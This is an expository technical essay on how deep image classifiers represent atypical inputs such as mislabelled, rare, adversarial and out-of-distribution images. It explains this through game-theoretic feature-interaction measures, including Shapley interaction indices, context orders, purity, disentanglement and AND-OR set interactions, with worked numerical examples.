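# How Deep Networks Represent Atypical Inputs, Analysed Through Feature Interactions

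## Atypical inputs and interacting features

An image classifier is a program, now usually a deep neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one number for each class on a fixed list, such as "bird", "ship" or "truck". The parts of the picture rarely affect these numbers independently. A patch (a square region of the image) showing an eye may have little effect unless a patch showing a beak appears beside it. Researchers call such joint effects feature interactions and measure them to learn how a network reaches its answer. They also use these measurements to compare typical images with atypical inputs, which are unlike most training examples of their class. Atypical inputs include mislabelled photographs, strange but genuine photographs, pictures that an attacker has altered, and pictures of things absent from the training data. The differences between these kinds affect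 what a measurement on each can show.

### Class scores, loss and overfitting

The last step of a classifier converts its class scores into probabilities that add up to one. Studies of interactions usually analyse the score for a single class. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the log-odds of the correct label, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives that label. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.9 gives about 2.2 and one of 0.99 gives about 4.6. Log-odds make effects easier to add and compare because they keep growing with further evidence even when the probability is close to one and barely changes.

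Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss on a set of labelled images. The usual loss for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. Training loss is the average over the training images, and test loss is the average over images not used in training. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training images without improving as much on new ones. Zhang and colleagues divide training roughly into a learning phase and an overfitting phase, with the second starting when the gap begins to widen.

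Large networks usually fit almost everything they train on. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, noted that standard training reaches 95 to 100 per cent accuracy on the training images even when test accuracy is much lower, and that it usually fits plainly wrong labels too. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained 20 networks that differed only in their random starting parameters, and all 20 fit the labels almost perfectly. On new images, the networks' accuracy stayed near chance, and they grew more confident while their predictions diverged. Twenty networks trained on the true labels gave similar predictions on new images. A correct answer on a training image is therefore weak evidence that the network has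 found anything in it that carries over to other images, so it is worth examining how the network reaches that answer.

### Kinds of atypical input

Researchers use "hard", "outlier", "atypical" and "out-of-distribution" loosely. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) found that methods for spotting difficult training examples often target different kinds of difficulty under the same name. Their taxonomy first separates examples by whether the label or the image is unusual.

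A mislabelled image is atypical because of its label. The photograph may show an ordinary car that has been labelled "truck". Such errors can be spread evenly across classes or occur more often between similar ones, since a car is more likely to be mislabelled "truck" than "dog". The error is in the data, regardless of which network is trained. The outliers in the main interaction experiment are mostly of this kind. In *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs*, Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2021) added slight noise to some training images and gave them random labels. Applying a finding about such images to a correctly labelled image of a rare bird requires further argument.

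Rare but correctly labelled images make up what statisticians call the long tail, the many uncommon appearances of a class. Seedat and colleagues reserve the word "atypical" for these images. The process that produced the training data can yield them, though it seldom does, so they are valid examples and a practitioner may want to collect more like them. Their features may matter more than their low frequency. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) defines the tail by features that do not match the common pattern of the class, such as those of oddly written 3s among handwritten digits.

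A rare training image and a mislabelled one can be hard to tell apart, because the other examples predict neither label. Feldman and Zhang measured this with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a network classifies a training image correctly when the training set includes it, minus the probability when the set leaves it out. They estimated the scores by training thousands of networks on random subsets containing 70 per cent of the data. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32 per cent of the images scored 0.3 or more, and the highest scorers were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures. Removing that 32 per cent lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of images at random, so memorising at least some of them improves accuracy on new images.

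In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a training penalty that stopped memorisation also prevented a network from learning classes with fewer than 80 training images, while its effect on larger classes was mixed. Cleaning a dataset carries a similar risk. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) reports that filters that use common difficulty metrics to remove wrong labels can also discard difficult images with correct labels. These filters miss a distinction that *APEX* (2026) adopts from earlier research. More examples like a valid but unusual image would reduce the uncertainty about it, whereas uncertainty that comes from noise is irreducible.

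Images are usually called "hard" if a network has a high loss on them, so the definition depends on the network. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) examined how far difficulty is a property of the image itself. They trained 40 copies of one small network on CIFAR-10 and scored every training image in several ways. The rankings were unstable even when scores were averaged over five runs, with the median image moving by 3 to 10 per cent of the length of the whole list between two such averages. However, one common dimension accounted for most of the variation among the scores, which suggests that some difficulty comes from the data. Only a minority of images had scores that did not depend on the network's design. Zhang and colleagues report a more extreme case in their "confusing samples", which are images that a particular network classifies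 through complex interactions that largely cancel one another. Two networks of similar accuracy usually had entirely different sets of confusing samples.

An image's difficulty also does not always predict whether a network will misclassify it. In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) rated the difficulty of test images by how much human annotators disagreed, how mixed the labels of similar-looking images were, and how late in the network's layers its prediction stabilised. The network still misclassified some images that were easy by all three measures, including an airplane seen directly from the side, with its wings hidden, that resembled a ship. Other airplanes were easy for people and well represented in the data but difficult for the network, apparently because a contrail looked like a bird's neck or leg.

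An adversarial image is an ordinary image that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to alter the network's answer. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue that the weakness lies in the data for some images and in the network for others. Some attacks manipulate brittle patterns that predict the class across the dataset, so they tend to work on other networks with the same training. Other attacks exploit bugs, which are blind spots specific to one set of parameters. The two kinds respond differently to random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. About 95 per cent of the images from a standard attack kept the attacker's label after these changes, while about 86 per cent of the images from attacks designed not to transfer to other networks reverted to the original label. Bugs were more common among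 weak attacks than strong ones, and there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

Images corrupted by blur, noise, bad weather or heavy compression look different but keep their class. Whether such an image is atypical depends on the training set. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that blur and noise were atypical for networks trained only on ImageNet, but the huge collections that researchers now gather from the web already contain both. Using a standard distance between the features of image sets, they found that ImageNet-C, the classic benchmark of corrupted images, was about 40 from one such web collection, while a new set of deliberately artificial distortions was about 70 from it. ImageNet-era results on corrupted images may therefore concern images that are typical for a current network.

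Out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from a different source than the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, in which known classes look different, from semantic shift, in which new classes appear that the classifier has no correct label for. Near-OOD images resemble the training data more than far-OOD images do, but researchers draw the boundaries differently. Seedat and colleagues classify a noisy photograph as near-OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) classifies it as in-distribution, because a classifier should be able to handle it, and uses near-OOD to mean a new class in a familiar visual style.

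Whether an image is OOD depends on its relation to the training distribution, not on the network's response, which may be much the same as for a typical image. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. Li, Lu and their co-authors trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by how far the network's internal features for them lay from those for the training images. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. *Are All Outliers Alike?* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two types of OOD image, those far from every class and those between two classes, and shows that detectors suited to one type miss the other.

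### What it means for patches to interact

Researchers can show a network only a few patches of an image by masking the rest, which means replacing the hidden patches with a fixed baseline value, usually a mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds for "bird" are −3 when a photograph of a bird is fully masked, a probability of about 5 per cent. Showing only the eye patch raises the log-odds to −2.5, and showing only the beak patch raises them to −2. If the two effects simply added up, showing both patches would give −1.5, or 18 per cent. If the network instead returns +1, or 73 per cent, the extra 2.5 is the interaction between the two patches.

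Interactions can also be negative. If either of two patches is nearly enough for the answer on its own, showing both has less effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) describes such interactions as redundant or suppressive. Interaction also differs from correlation between the inputs, as *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) stresses. Eyes and beaks occur together in most photographs of birds, but a network that only added their separate effects would have no interaction between them.

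Many methods for explaining classifiers give each patch or pixel a single importance value, and *H-Sets* (2026) criticises them for ignoring interactions. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, does take interactions into account, because it averages a patch's effect over the different sets of other patches that may accompany it. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes that this allows for a region mattering differently depending on what else is present. But the result is still one number per patch. In the bird example, the Shapley value splits the surplus equally, which gives the eye 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75 and the beak 1 + 1.25 = 2.25.

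A second network could have no interaction, with the eye always adding 1.75 and the beak always adding 2.25. Both networks' scores go from −3 to +1, and both networks receive the same list of importances. But hiding the beak lowers the second network's score to −1.25 and the first network's to −2.5. For any such list, one can construct a network that simply adds up the values, so one cannot tell from the list alone whether patches work together.

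The surplus may depend on what else is visible. An eye and a beak might reinforce each other when the rest of the picture is hidden, or only when the outline of the head and the sky behind it are visible. Cheng and colleagues showed in 2021 that the training task can affect which kind of interaction a network relies on. They pasted bird heads onto small photographs and set up two tasks. The first was to tell pictures with a bird head from pictures without one, and a beak and eyes were enough for that. The second was to tell whole heads from partial ones, which can't be done from any single part. Networks trained on the second task relied more on interactions that involve most of the image.

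Those experiments come from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The group and its collaborators have produced most of the interaction measurements on atypical inputs, so tests by other researchers are valuable.

A network may recognise an atypical image by small local combinations of patches, as it may a typical one, or by combinations that need almost the whole image. Both are plausible, and only measurement can show which occurs. Suppose a photograph of a bird is labelled "truck". Eyes and beaks in the other training images push the network towards "bird", so it cannot easily reach "truck" through familiar small combinations and may have to rely on a conjunction of many patches that occurs only in this photograph. But a scratch or a stray logo in one corner could identify the photograph just as well, and that would be a small combination. A bird in a rare pose is a different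 case, because its familiar parts may still be present and indicate the correct label.

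## Pairwise interactions sorted by the size of their context

To find out whether a network relies on small combinations of patches or on most of the image, researchers measure the interaction between the same two patches while changing how much of the rest is visible. The measure comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might divide a reward they earn together. Here the patches are the players and the class score is the reward.

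### From the Shapley value to an interaction index

Let N be the set of all n patches in an image and S any subset of N. The score v(S) is the network's output for a chosen class when only the patches in S are visible, so v(N) is the score for the whole image and v(∅) for a fully masked one.

Papers compute interactions from different scores, and interactions measured on different scales are not directly comparable. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the log-odds of the correct label as an example of a score, whereas *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the logarithm of a label's probability. If a fully masked image gives a probability of 0.5 and each of two patches always adds 2 to the log-odds, the patches do not interact on the log-odds scale. On the log-probability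 scale, one patch raises the score from −0.69 to −0.13, and both together raise it only to −0.02, so the interaction is about −0.46. The logarithm of a probability cannot exceed zero, and this limit alone can produce a negative interaction.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, as Hart notes in *Shapley Value* (2008). To see how it weights the different sets of accompanying patches, imagine revealing a masked image one patch at a time in random order. The Shapley value φ(i) is the average change in the score at the moment when patch i appears:

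φ(i) = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of patches in S, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the patches in S appear before patch i. Patch i is equally likely to appear at any position, so every size of S has the same total weight. The Shapley values of all the patches add up to v(N) − v(∅).

The Shapley interaction index I(i,j) is the difference between two Shapley values of patch i, one with patch j always visible and one with patch j always hidden. Take a particular context S, meaning the other patches that are visible. Revealing patch i changes the score by v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{j}) if j is visible and by v(S∪{i}) − v(S) if it is hidden. Subtracting the second from the first gives

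Δv(S,i,j) = v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S)

Swapping i and j doesn't change Δv. For the eye and beak in the bird example, with nothing else visible, Δv is 1 + 2.5 + 2 − 3 = 2.5, the surplus found before. The index is the mean of Δv over every possible context S, weighted by |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!.

According to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Owen first defined this index for pairs, and Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later. Grabisch extended it to larger groups. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, then showed which assumptions lead to it. The index of a sum of two games must be the sum of their indices. A player who adds the same amount to every group must have no interaction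 with anyone, and relabelling the players must make no difference. Finally, the interaction within a group must equal the interaction among all but one of its members when the remaining member is always present, minus their interaction when that member is absent. Only one index satisfies these conditions and reduces to the Shapley value for a single player.

This uniqueness depends on starting from the Shapley value. Grabisch and Roubens derived a second index in the same way from the Banzhaf value, which gives every context equal weight, whatever its size. Most subsets of a large set contain about half its members, so with 1,024 patches the Banzhaf index puts more than 99 per cent of its weight on contexts with 45 to 55 per cent of the other patches. The Shapley index spreads its weight evenly over all sizes. Fujimoto and his co-authors also found the last of the four conditions rather technical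 and made to fit, and replaced it with a condition on groups that behave like a single player. None of these arguments shows that one weighting of the context sizes suits image classifiers better than another.

### One value for each context size

The choice of weighting matters less if one reports each context size separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, split the index in this way. The pairwise interaction of context order m is

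I^(m)(i,j) = the mean of Δv(S,i,j) over all contexts S with exactly m patches

The order runs from 0, when every other patch is hidden, to n − 2, when every other patch is visible. Write C(a,b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(n−2, m) contexts of size m, and the weight of each in the Shapley index works out as 1 / [(n−1) × C(n−2, m)]. All contexts of one size therefore have a combined weight of 1/(n−1), and the index is the plain mean of its parts:

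I(i,j) = [ I^(0)(i,j) + I^(1)(i,j) + … + I^(n−2)(i,j) ] / (n − 1)

The values at individual orders can show differences that disappear in the mean. For example, a pair of patches with the values 1, 0 and −1 at three successive orders has an index of zero, even though the patches reinforce each other in a masked image and interfere with each other in a nearly complete one. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022), from a different research group, uses the same definition with a fixed context size.

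Deng and colleagues stress that low-order and high-order interactions describe the same pair of patches in different amounts of context. The order does not depend on the distance between the patches, so patches in opposite corners of an image can have a strong interaction of order 0. The word "order" also has other meanings in the literature. In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), the order of an index is the size of the largest group to which the index can give a nonzero value.

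### How the interactions add up to the score

The interactions of all pairs and orders, together with the effects of single patches, account for the whole score. Let φ^(m)(i) be the mean effect of revealing patch i when exactly m other patches are visible. Ren and colleagues prove that enlarging the context by one patch changes this effect by the average interaction of that order:

φ^(m+1)(i) − φ^(m)(i) = the mean of I^(m)(i,j) over all other patches j

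One can therefore start from φ^(0)(i) = v({i}) − v(∅), the effect of the patch on a fully masked image, and reach φ^(m)(i) by adding the average interactions of orders 0 to m − 1. The Shapley value is the mean of the n quantities φ^(0)(i) to φ^(n−1)(i). An interaction of order m contributes only to those with a larger context, and there are n − 1 − m of these. Adding up the Shapley values of all patches then gives the efficiency property:

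v(N) = v(∅) + Σ over i of [ v({i}) − v(∅) ] + Σ over i ≠ j and m of w(m) × I^(m)(i,j)

w(m) = (n − 1 − m) / [ n(n − 1) ]

The last sum runs over ordered pairs, so (i,j) and (j,i) both count.

The efficiency property guarantees that the decomposition accounts for the whole output. This is an algebraic identity that holds for any function of the visible patches, including a random one, so it is not evidence that a network computes its answer by combining pairs.

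The weights also affect how to read a graph of interactions against order, because they fall steadily from 1/n at order 0 to 1/[n(n−1)] at order n − 2. To measure interaction strength, Cheng and colleagues divided images into a 32-by-32 grid of 1,024 patches. On that grid, an interaction of order 0 counts 1,023 times as much towards the score as an equally large one of the highest order, and about ten times as much as one of order 0.9n. So a high peak at the right-hand end of the graph can account for only a modest part of the score. Ren and colleagues plotted both the plain and the weighted values in their work on attacks.

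### An example with four patches

In an image with four patches, patches 1 and 2 have one possible context at m = 0 (nothing else visible), two at m = 1 (patch 3 or patch 4) and one at m = 2 (both). The table gives I^(m)(1,2) for three invented score functions, each equal to 1 under the stated condition and 0 otherwise.

| The score is 1 when | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | Index I(1,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
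| patches 1 and 2 are both visible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| all four patches are visible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| at least one patch is visible | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |

With the first function, neither patch has any effect alone, but the two together add 1, so Δv is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in every context. With the second, patches 1 and 2 have no effect until patches 3 and 4 are also visible, so Δv is 0 in the smaller contexts and 1 in the largest. With the third, either patch alone raises the score to 1 when all the others are masked, so Δv is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Once a third patch is visible, the score is already 1 and neither patch changes it, so Δv is 0.

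The efficiency property holds in each case. For the first function, only the ordered pairs (1,2) and (2,1) interact, and they contribute 2 × (3 + 2 + 1)/12 = 1. For the second, all 12 ordered pairs have an interaction of 1 at m = 2, where the weight is 1/12, so the total is again 1. For the third, the four single patches contribute 4 and the pairs contribute 12 × (3/12) × (−1) = −3, which leaves 1. The unsplit index does not divide the score in this way. Under the first function, patches 1 and 2 have Shapley values of ½ each and an index of 1, which add up to 2, although the whole score is 1.

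The signs of the interactions match an interpretation from decision theory. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) associates a positive index with behaviour like taking a minimum, where everything must be present, and a negative index with behaviour like taking a maximum, where any one thing is enough.

A local pattern, such as an eye beside a beak, produces interactions at every context order, because adding context does not remove it. A memorised whole image produces them only at the highest order. For example, if a network gives a mislabelled photograph its assigned label only when every patch is in place, the interactions for that label are zero until the context is complete. Redundant evidence, by contrast, produces weak interactions at the highest orders, because a network that can recognise a bird from any of several parts still recognises it almost as well when two of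 them are removed from an otherwise complete picture.

The reasoning does not work as well in reverse, because patterns of intermediate size also grow with the context. Suppose that the score is 1 when patches 1, 2 and 3 are all visible. The values for patches 1 and 2 are then 0, ½ and 1, since one of the two contexts of size 1 contains patch 3. The general rule follows from a formula in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*. If a pattern adds 1 to the score only when all k of its patches are visible, then any two of those patches have

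I^(m)(i,j) = C(m, k−2) / C(n−2, k−2)

This is the probability that a random context of size m contains the rest of the pattern. On a grid of 1,024 patches, a pattern of ten patches covers about 1 per cent of the image. The interaction between two of its patches is about 0.4 per cent of its full size when half the image is visible, 44 per cent at order 0.9n and 67 per cent at order 0.95n. Plotted against order, this looks like a high-order interaction, although the network needs only ten patches.

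Strong interactions at high context orders are therefore compatible with the network memorising a whole image, but they do not show that it does. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their technical note that I^(m) mixes patterns of different sizes. Set interactions, which measure the effect of a group of patches at once, separate those sizes. Cheng and colleagues also point out that high-order interactions can be seen as simple rather than complex, because they measure how much removing one or two patches damages an almost complete image.

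### Interaction strength and average interaction

With 1,024 patches there are 523,776 pairs, each with 1,023 orders, so researchers estimate the values by sampling and summarise them across pairs and images. The most common summary is interaction strength:

Strength(m) = the mean of |I^(m)(i,j)| over all pairs and images

The vertical bars drop the sign. Strength measures how far the network's output, at a given amount of context, departs from the sum of the effects of separate patches. Because it is a mean over all pairs, patterns of only a few patches have little influence on it. In the four-patch example, the pattern of patches 1 and 2 involves one pair in six and gives a strength of 1/6 at every order. The whole-image pattern adds the same amount to the score, but it involves every pair and gives a strength of 1 at the highest order.

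Papers often divide the strength at each order by the mean strength across orders. Deng and colleagues call the result J^(m), but Ren and colleagues use that symbol for the interactions multiplied by their efficiency weights. Dividing by the mean helps in comparing the shapes of profiles from different networks, but it removes the overall level. If the strengths at three orders are 1, 1 and 1 and the last grows to 4, the normalised values become 0.5, 0.5 and 2, so the first two appear to have halved even though their strengths did not change.

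The absolute value removes the difference between patches that need each other and patches that can replace each other. At order 0, a pair that adds 1 only when both patches are visible has the same strength as a pair in which either patch is enough. Keeping the signs gives the average interaction:

Average(m) = the mean of I^(m)(i,j) over all pairs and images

This number shows whether reinforcement or redundancy dominates at each order, but the two can cancel. If half the pairs have an interaction of 1 and half have −1, the average is 0, as in a network with no interactions. The strength is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it helps to have both measures. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021) dealt with a similar cancellation among the words of a sentence in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*. They grouped the words once to maximize the total surplus and once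 to minimize it, and reported the difference.

The average interaction also has a simpler meaning than its definition suggests. Let V(k) be the mean score when k randomly chosen patches are visible. Once one averages over all pairs and contexts, S∪{i,j} is equally likely to be any set of m + 2 patches, and similar reasoning applies to the other three terms of Δv. For a single image, the result is

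Average(m) = V(m+2) − 2V(m+1) + V(m)

The right-hand side measures how the curve of the mean score bends as more of the image becomes visible. At high orders, the average is positive if the score climbs faster and faster as the last patches return, and negative if it levels off. The average thus contains no information about which patches belong together, and one could calculate it without examining any pair. It can still show that a network needs nearly all of one image and only part of another.

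### Purity and disentanglement

Cheng and colleagues introduced purity to compare outliers with normal images:

Purity(m) = the mean of max(I^(m)(i,j), 0) over all pairs and images, divided by Strength(m)

The expression max(I, 0) keeps positive interactions and replaces negative ones with zero. Purity is 1 if every interaction is positive, 0 if every interaction is negative and ½ if the positive and negative interactions have the same total size. The formula gives the positive share of the total size, although Cheng and colleagues describe it as the percentage of interactions with positive effects. For example, one interaction of 9 and nine interactions of −1 have a purity of 9/18, or 50 per cent, but only one in ten is positive.

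Because max(I, 0) equals half of I + |I|, purity depends entirely on the two earlier measures:

Purity(m) = ½ × [ 1 + Average(m) / Strength(m) ]

Higher purity and a higher average are therefore not independent evidence, though they can disagree. An average of 0.02 with a strength of 0.1 gives a purity of 0.60, while an average of 0.03 with a strength of 0.3 gives 0.55. Patches that lower the class score can also have a positive interaction. Suppose two patches each lower the score by 2, and together they also lower it by 2. Their interaction is −2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 2, which is positive because the second patch does no further harm. Purity measures the direction of the difference between the patches' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects, so the score can still fall when both patches appear.

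All three measures use I^(m), which is already a mean over contexts, so they cannot show whether those contexts agreed. Consider a score that is 1 when patches 1 and 2 are visible and patch 3 is hidden, −1 when patches 1, 2 and 3 are all visible, and 0 otherwise. At m = 1, Δv for patches 1 and 2 is −1 if the context is patch 3 and 1 if it is patch 4. The mean is zero, and the pair appears not to interact. Disentanglement detects this kind of cancellation:

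D(m) = the mean of |I^(m)(i,j)|, divided by the mean of |Δv(S,i,j)| over all contexts of size m, with both means taken over all pairs and images

D(m) is 1 if each pair has an effect of the same sign in every context and close to 0 if the effects mostly cancel across contexts. In the example, the value for patches 1 and 2 at m = 1 is 0. The numerator is the interaction strength, so strength equals disentanglement multiplied by the typical size of a single Δv. When strength is low at some order, the individual effects are either small or large with differing signs, and D(m) helps to tell these cases apart.

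Ren and colleagues instead calculate the ratio for each pair and then average the ratios, so a pair with negligible effects has as much influence as a pair with large ones. If one pair has effects of size 10 that all agree and another has effects of size 0.1 that cancel completely, the average of the ratios is 0.5, whereas the formula of Cheng and colleagues gives about 0.99. The two measures share a name and a symbol, but their values are not directly comparable.

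Both versions equal 1 at m = 0 and m = n − 2 for any network with interactions at those orders, because each pair has only one context of that size and there is no other to compare it with. Near these two orders, contexts of the same size can differ in only a few patches, which makes agreement easier than at middle orders. Comparing two networks, or two kinds of image, at the same order is therefore safer than comparing different orders.

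Ren and colleagues interpret high disentanglement as a sign that interactions are specific to one class, and low disentanglement as a sign that they represent several. But the formula contains only one class's score. A pair of patches could raise the scores for "bird" and "ship" equally in every context and have a disentanglement of 1 for both. A high value shows that the effect on the chosen class is consistent, but testing whether the effect is specific to that class would require measuring the other classes too.

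## Interactions among whole sets of patches, and the limits of both measures

Set interactions separate the patterns of different sizes that I^(m) mixes, because they assign one effect to each set of patches. John Harsanyi, an economist, defined the measure in 1963 for cooperative games, and researchers call it the Harsanyi dividend. The set interaction of S is

H(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) × v(T)

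The formula adds the score for S, subtracts the scores for its subsets one patch smaller, adds the scores for those two patches smaller, and so on. For two patches, it gives their pairwise interaction of context order 0. The set order is the number of patches in S.

Suppose the bird photograph has a third patch, which shows a wing. The log-odds are still −3 for the fully masked image, −2.5 with the eye, −2 with the beak and +1 with both. They are −2 with the wing alone, −1.5 with the eye and wing, −1 with the beak and wing, and +3 with all three patches. The eye and beak have a set interaction of 2.5, while the wing adds 1 and has no pairwise interaction with either of them. Together, these effects would give log-odds of −3 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 2.5 = 2 for all three patches. The network returns 3, so the set interaction of the three patches is 3 − 2 = 1.

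### Why the sum always matches the network

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that the set interactions add up to the network's output for any choice of visible patches:

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ over all nonempty T ⊆ S of H(T)

Each set interaction works like a logical AND. It contributes H(T) when every patch in T is visible and nothing otherwise. The formula reproduces the score for all 2^n masked versions of an image with n patches.

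Like the efficiency property of pairwise interactions, this exact match is an algebraic identity. H(S) is defined as whatever the smaller sets leave unexplained, so the total always matches. The formula turns 2^n scores into v(∅) and 2^n − 1 effects, which contain the same information. We learn something about a network from a decomposition only if most of the effects are negligible (sparsity) or the same effects recur in other images or networks (transfer).

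AND interactions describe redundant evidence clumsily. If a score is 1 whenever at least one of four patches is visible, all 15 nonempty sets have a set interaction of 1 or −1. Ren, Gao and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises the sky from any one of many blue patches. They therefore also use OR interactions, which contribute their effect as soon as any patch in the set is visible:

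H_or(S) = −Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) × v(N∖T)

Here N∖T is the image with the patches in T hidden. Up to a sign, this formula is the AND formula with "visible" and "hidden" exchanged. It describes the four-patch case with a single interaction.

To use both kinds together, researchers divide the score into two parts, v = v_and + v_or, and apply the AND formula to the first and the OR formula to the second. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues state the matching theorem for any such division in their study of confusing samples. With ten patches there are 2,048 effects for 1,024 scores, so infinitely many AND-OR models match the network exactly. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes the usual way to choose a division. The method gives half of v to each part, adds an adjustable number γ to one half and subtracts it from the other, and tunes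 γ for every masked input to minimise the total absolute size of all the effects. This type of penalty tends to push many effects to zero.

Some of the sparsity therefore comes from the extraction method. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) found that this procedure gave sparser interactions than plain Harsanyi dividends on the same networks. The sparsity also depends on the network, since no choice of γ could make a table of random numbers sparse. Interaction counts from two studies are thus comparable only if both studies extracted the interactions in the same way.

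### How few interactions are enough

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, counted the interactions in four image classifiers, a range of language models and PointNet, a classifier of three-dimensional shapes. For the image classifiers, they used 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one from each class, with ten patches per image. They called an interaction salient if its effect exceeded 2 per cent of the average difference in score between a complete input and a fully masked one. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the models, out of about 2,000 possible ones (about 1,000 for PointNet), and depended little on model size.

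They then kept only the 100 strongest interactions for each input and used them to predict the scores of all its masked versions. The predictions had an R² of 0.997, so they missed only about 0.3 per cent of the variance in the scores. This is strong evidence that the outputs have a compact description, but weaker evidence about any single atypical image, because R² was calculated for all the inputs together. Inputs whose scores vary widely affect it most, and a few images whose scores vary little could be predicted badly without lowering it much. Zhang, Ren and Lou also acknowledge that AND-OR interactions are only one possible representation of what a network computes.

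The tests of transfer used inputs with hand-labelled parts. For a network that detects eyeglasses, 50 photographs of faces were divided into nine parts, such as the nose and the left eye, so a set of parts meant the same thing in every photograph. The 100 most frequent salient interactions covered 83.0 per cent of those in an average face. For 100 motorbike shapes, the figure was 68.7 per cent. If all interactions were equally common, 100 would cover only about a tenth, so the networks reuse combinations within a class. The squares of an ordinary patch grid do not correspond across photographs, because the top left square may show a wing in one and sky in the next. It is also unclear whether the uncovered interactions are spread evenly across examples or come mostly from unusual ones.

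### Do atypical images meet the conditions for sparsity?

Zhang, Ren and Lou explain the sparsity by two criteria, both of which concern V(k), the mean score when k randomly chosen patches are visible. The monotonicity criterion requires V(k) to rise as k rises. The smoothness criterion limits how sharply the curve can bend:

| V(k+2) − 2V(k+1) + V(k) | ≤ C/n

C is a constant, and the scores are rescaled so that a fully masked image scores 0 and the complete image scores below 1. The expression between the bars equals the average pairwise interaction of context order k. The smoothness criterion therefore limits the average interaction at every context order, and an image with an unusually large average at any order may fail it.

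For an image that meets both criteria, the number of salient interactions is at most M/(ηε), where ε is the salience threshold. M depends only on the curve V(k) and is the smallest total size that the summed effects of each set order can have while still reproducing the curve to within ε. The factor η measures how much of the individual effects remains after summing within each order, so it approaches zero if positive and negative effects cancel. Zhang, Ren and Lou computed M for 10,000 random curves that met the criteria and reported the 95th percentile, which was small compared with the number of possible interactions. They measured η rather than deriving it from theory. In the image classifiers it averaged 0.247 and exceeded 0.1 for about 87 per cent of images. For the other 13 per cent, the limit is at least ten times M/ε and may be too loose to be useful. Confusing samples are likely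 to be in this group, because they are defined by complex interactions that largely cancel.

The criteria hold for most of the inputs that Zhang, Ren and Lou tested, but many atypical images could still fail them. Ren, Gao and colleagues reported more detailed figures for language models. V(k) never fell for 84.5 to 89.9 per cent of sentences, depending on the model. The remaining sentences had more interactions (in one model, an average of 66 instead of 30), though still far fewer than the 1,024 possible. But the researchers had already discarded sentences on which the model had low confidence, and these may well have included many of the atypical ones.

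Some atypical images may fail these criteria. If a network recognises a memorised photograph only when every patch is visible, V(k) stays at zero until the last patch appears and then jumps to its full height. This curve breaks the smoothness criterion unless C is about as large as n, even though the network has only one set interaction for the image. The criteria are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary, so an image that fails them may have many interactions or few. For a bird labelled "truck", the first few visible patches may count as evidence for "bird" and lower the score for "truck", so V(k) would fall before it rises. No published measurement of V(k) on such images shows whether this happens.

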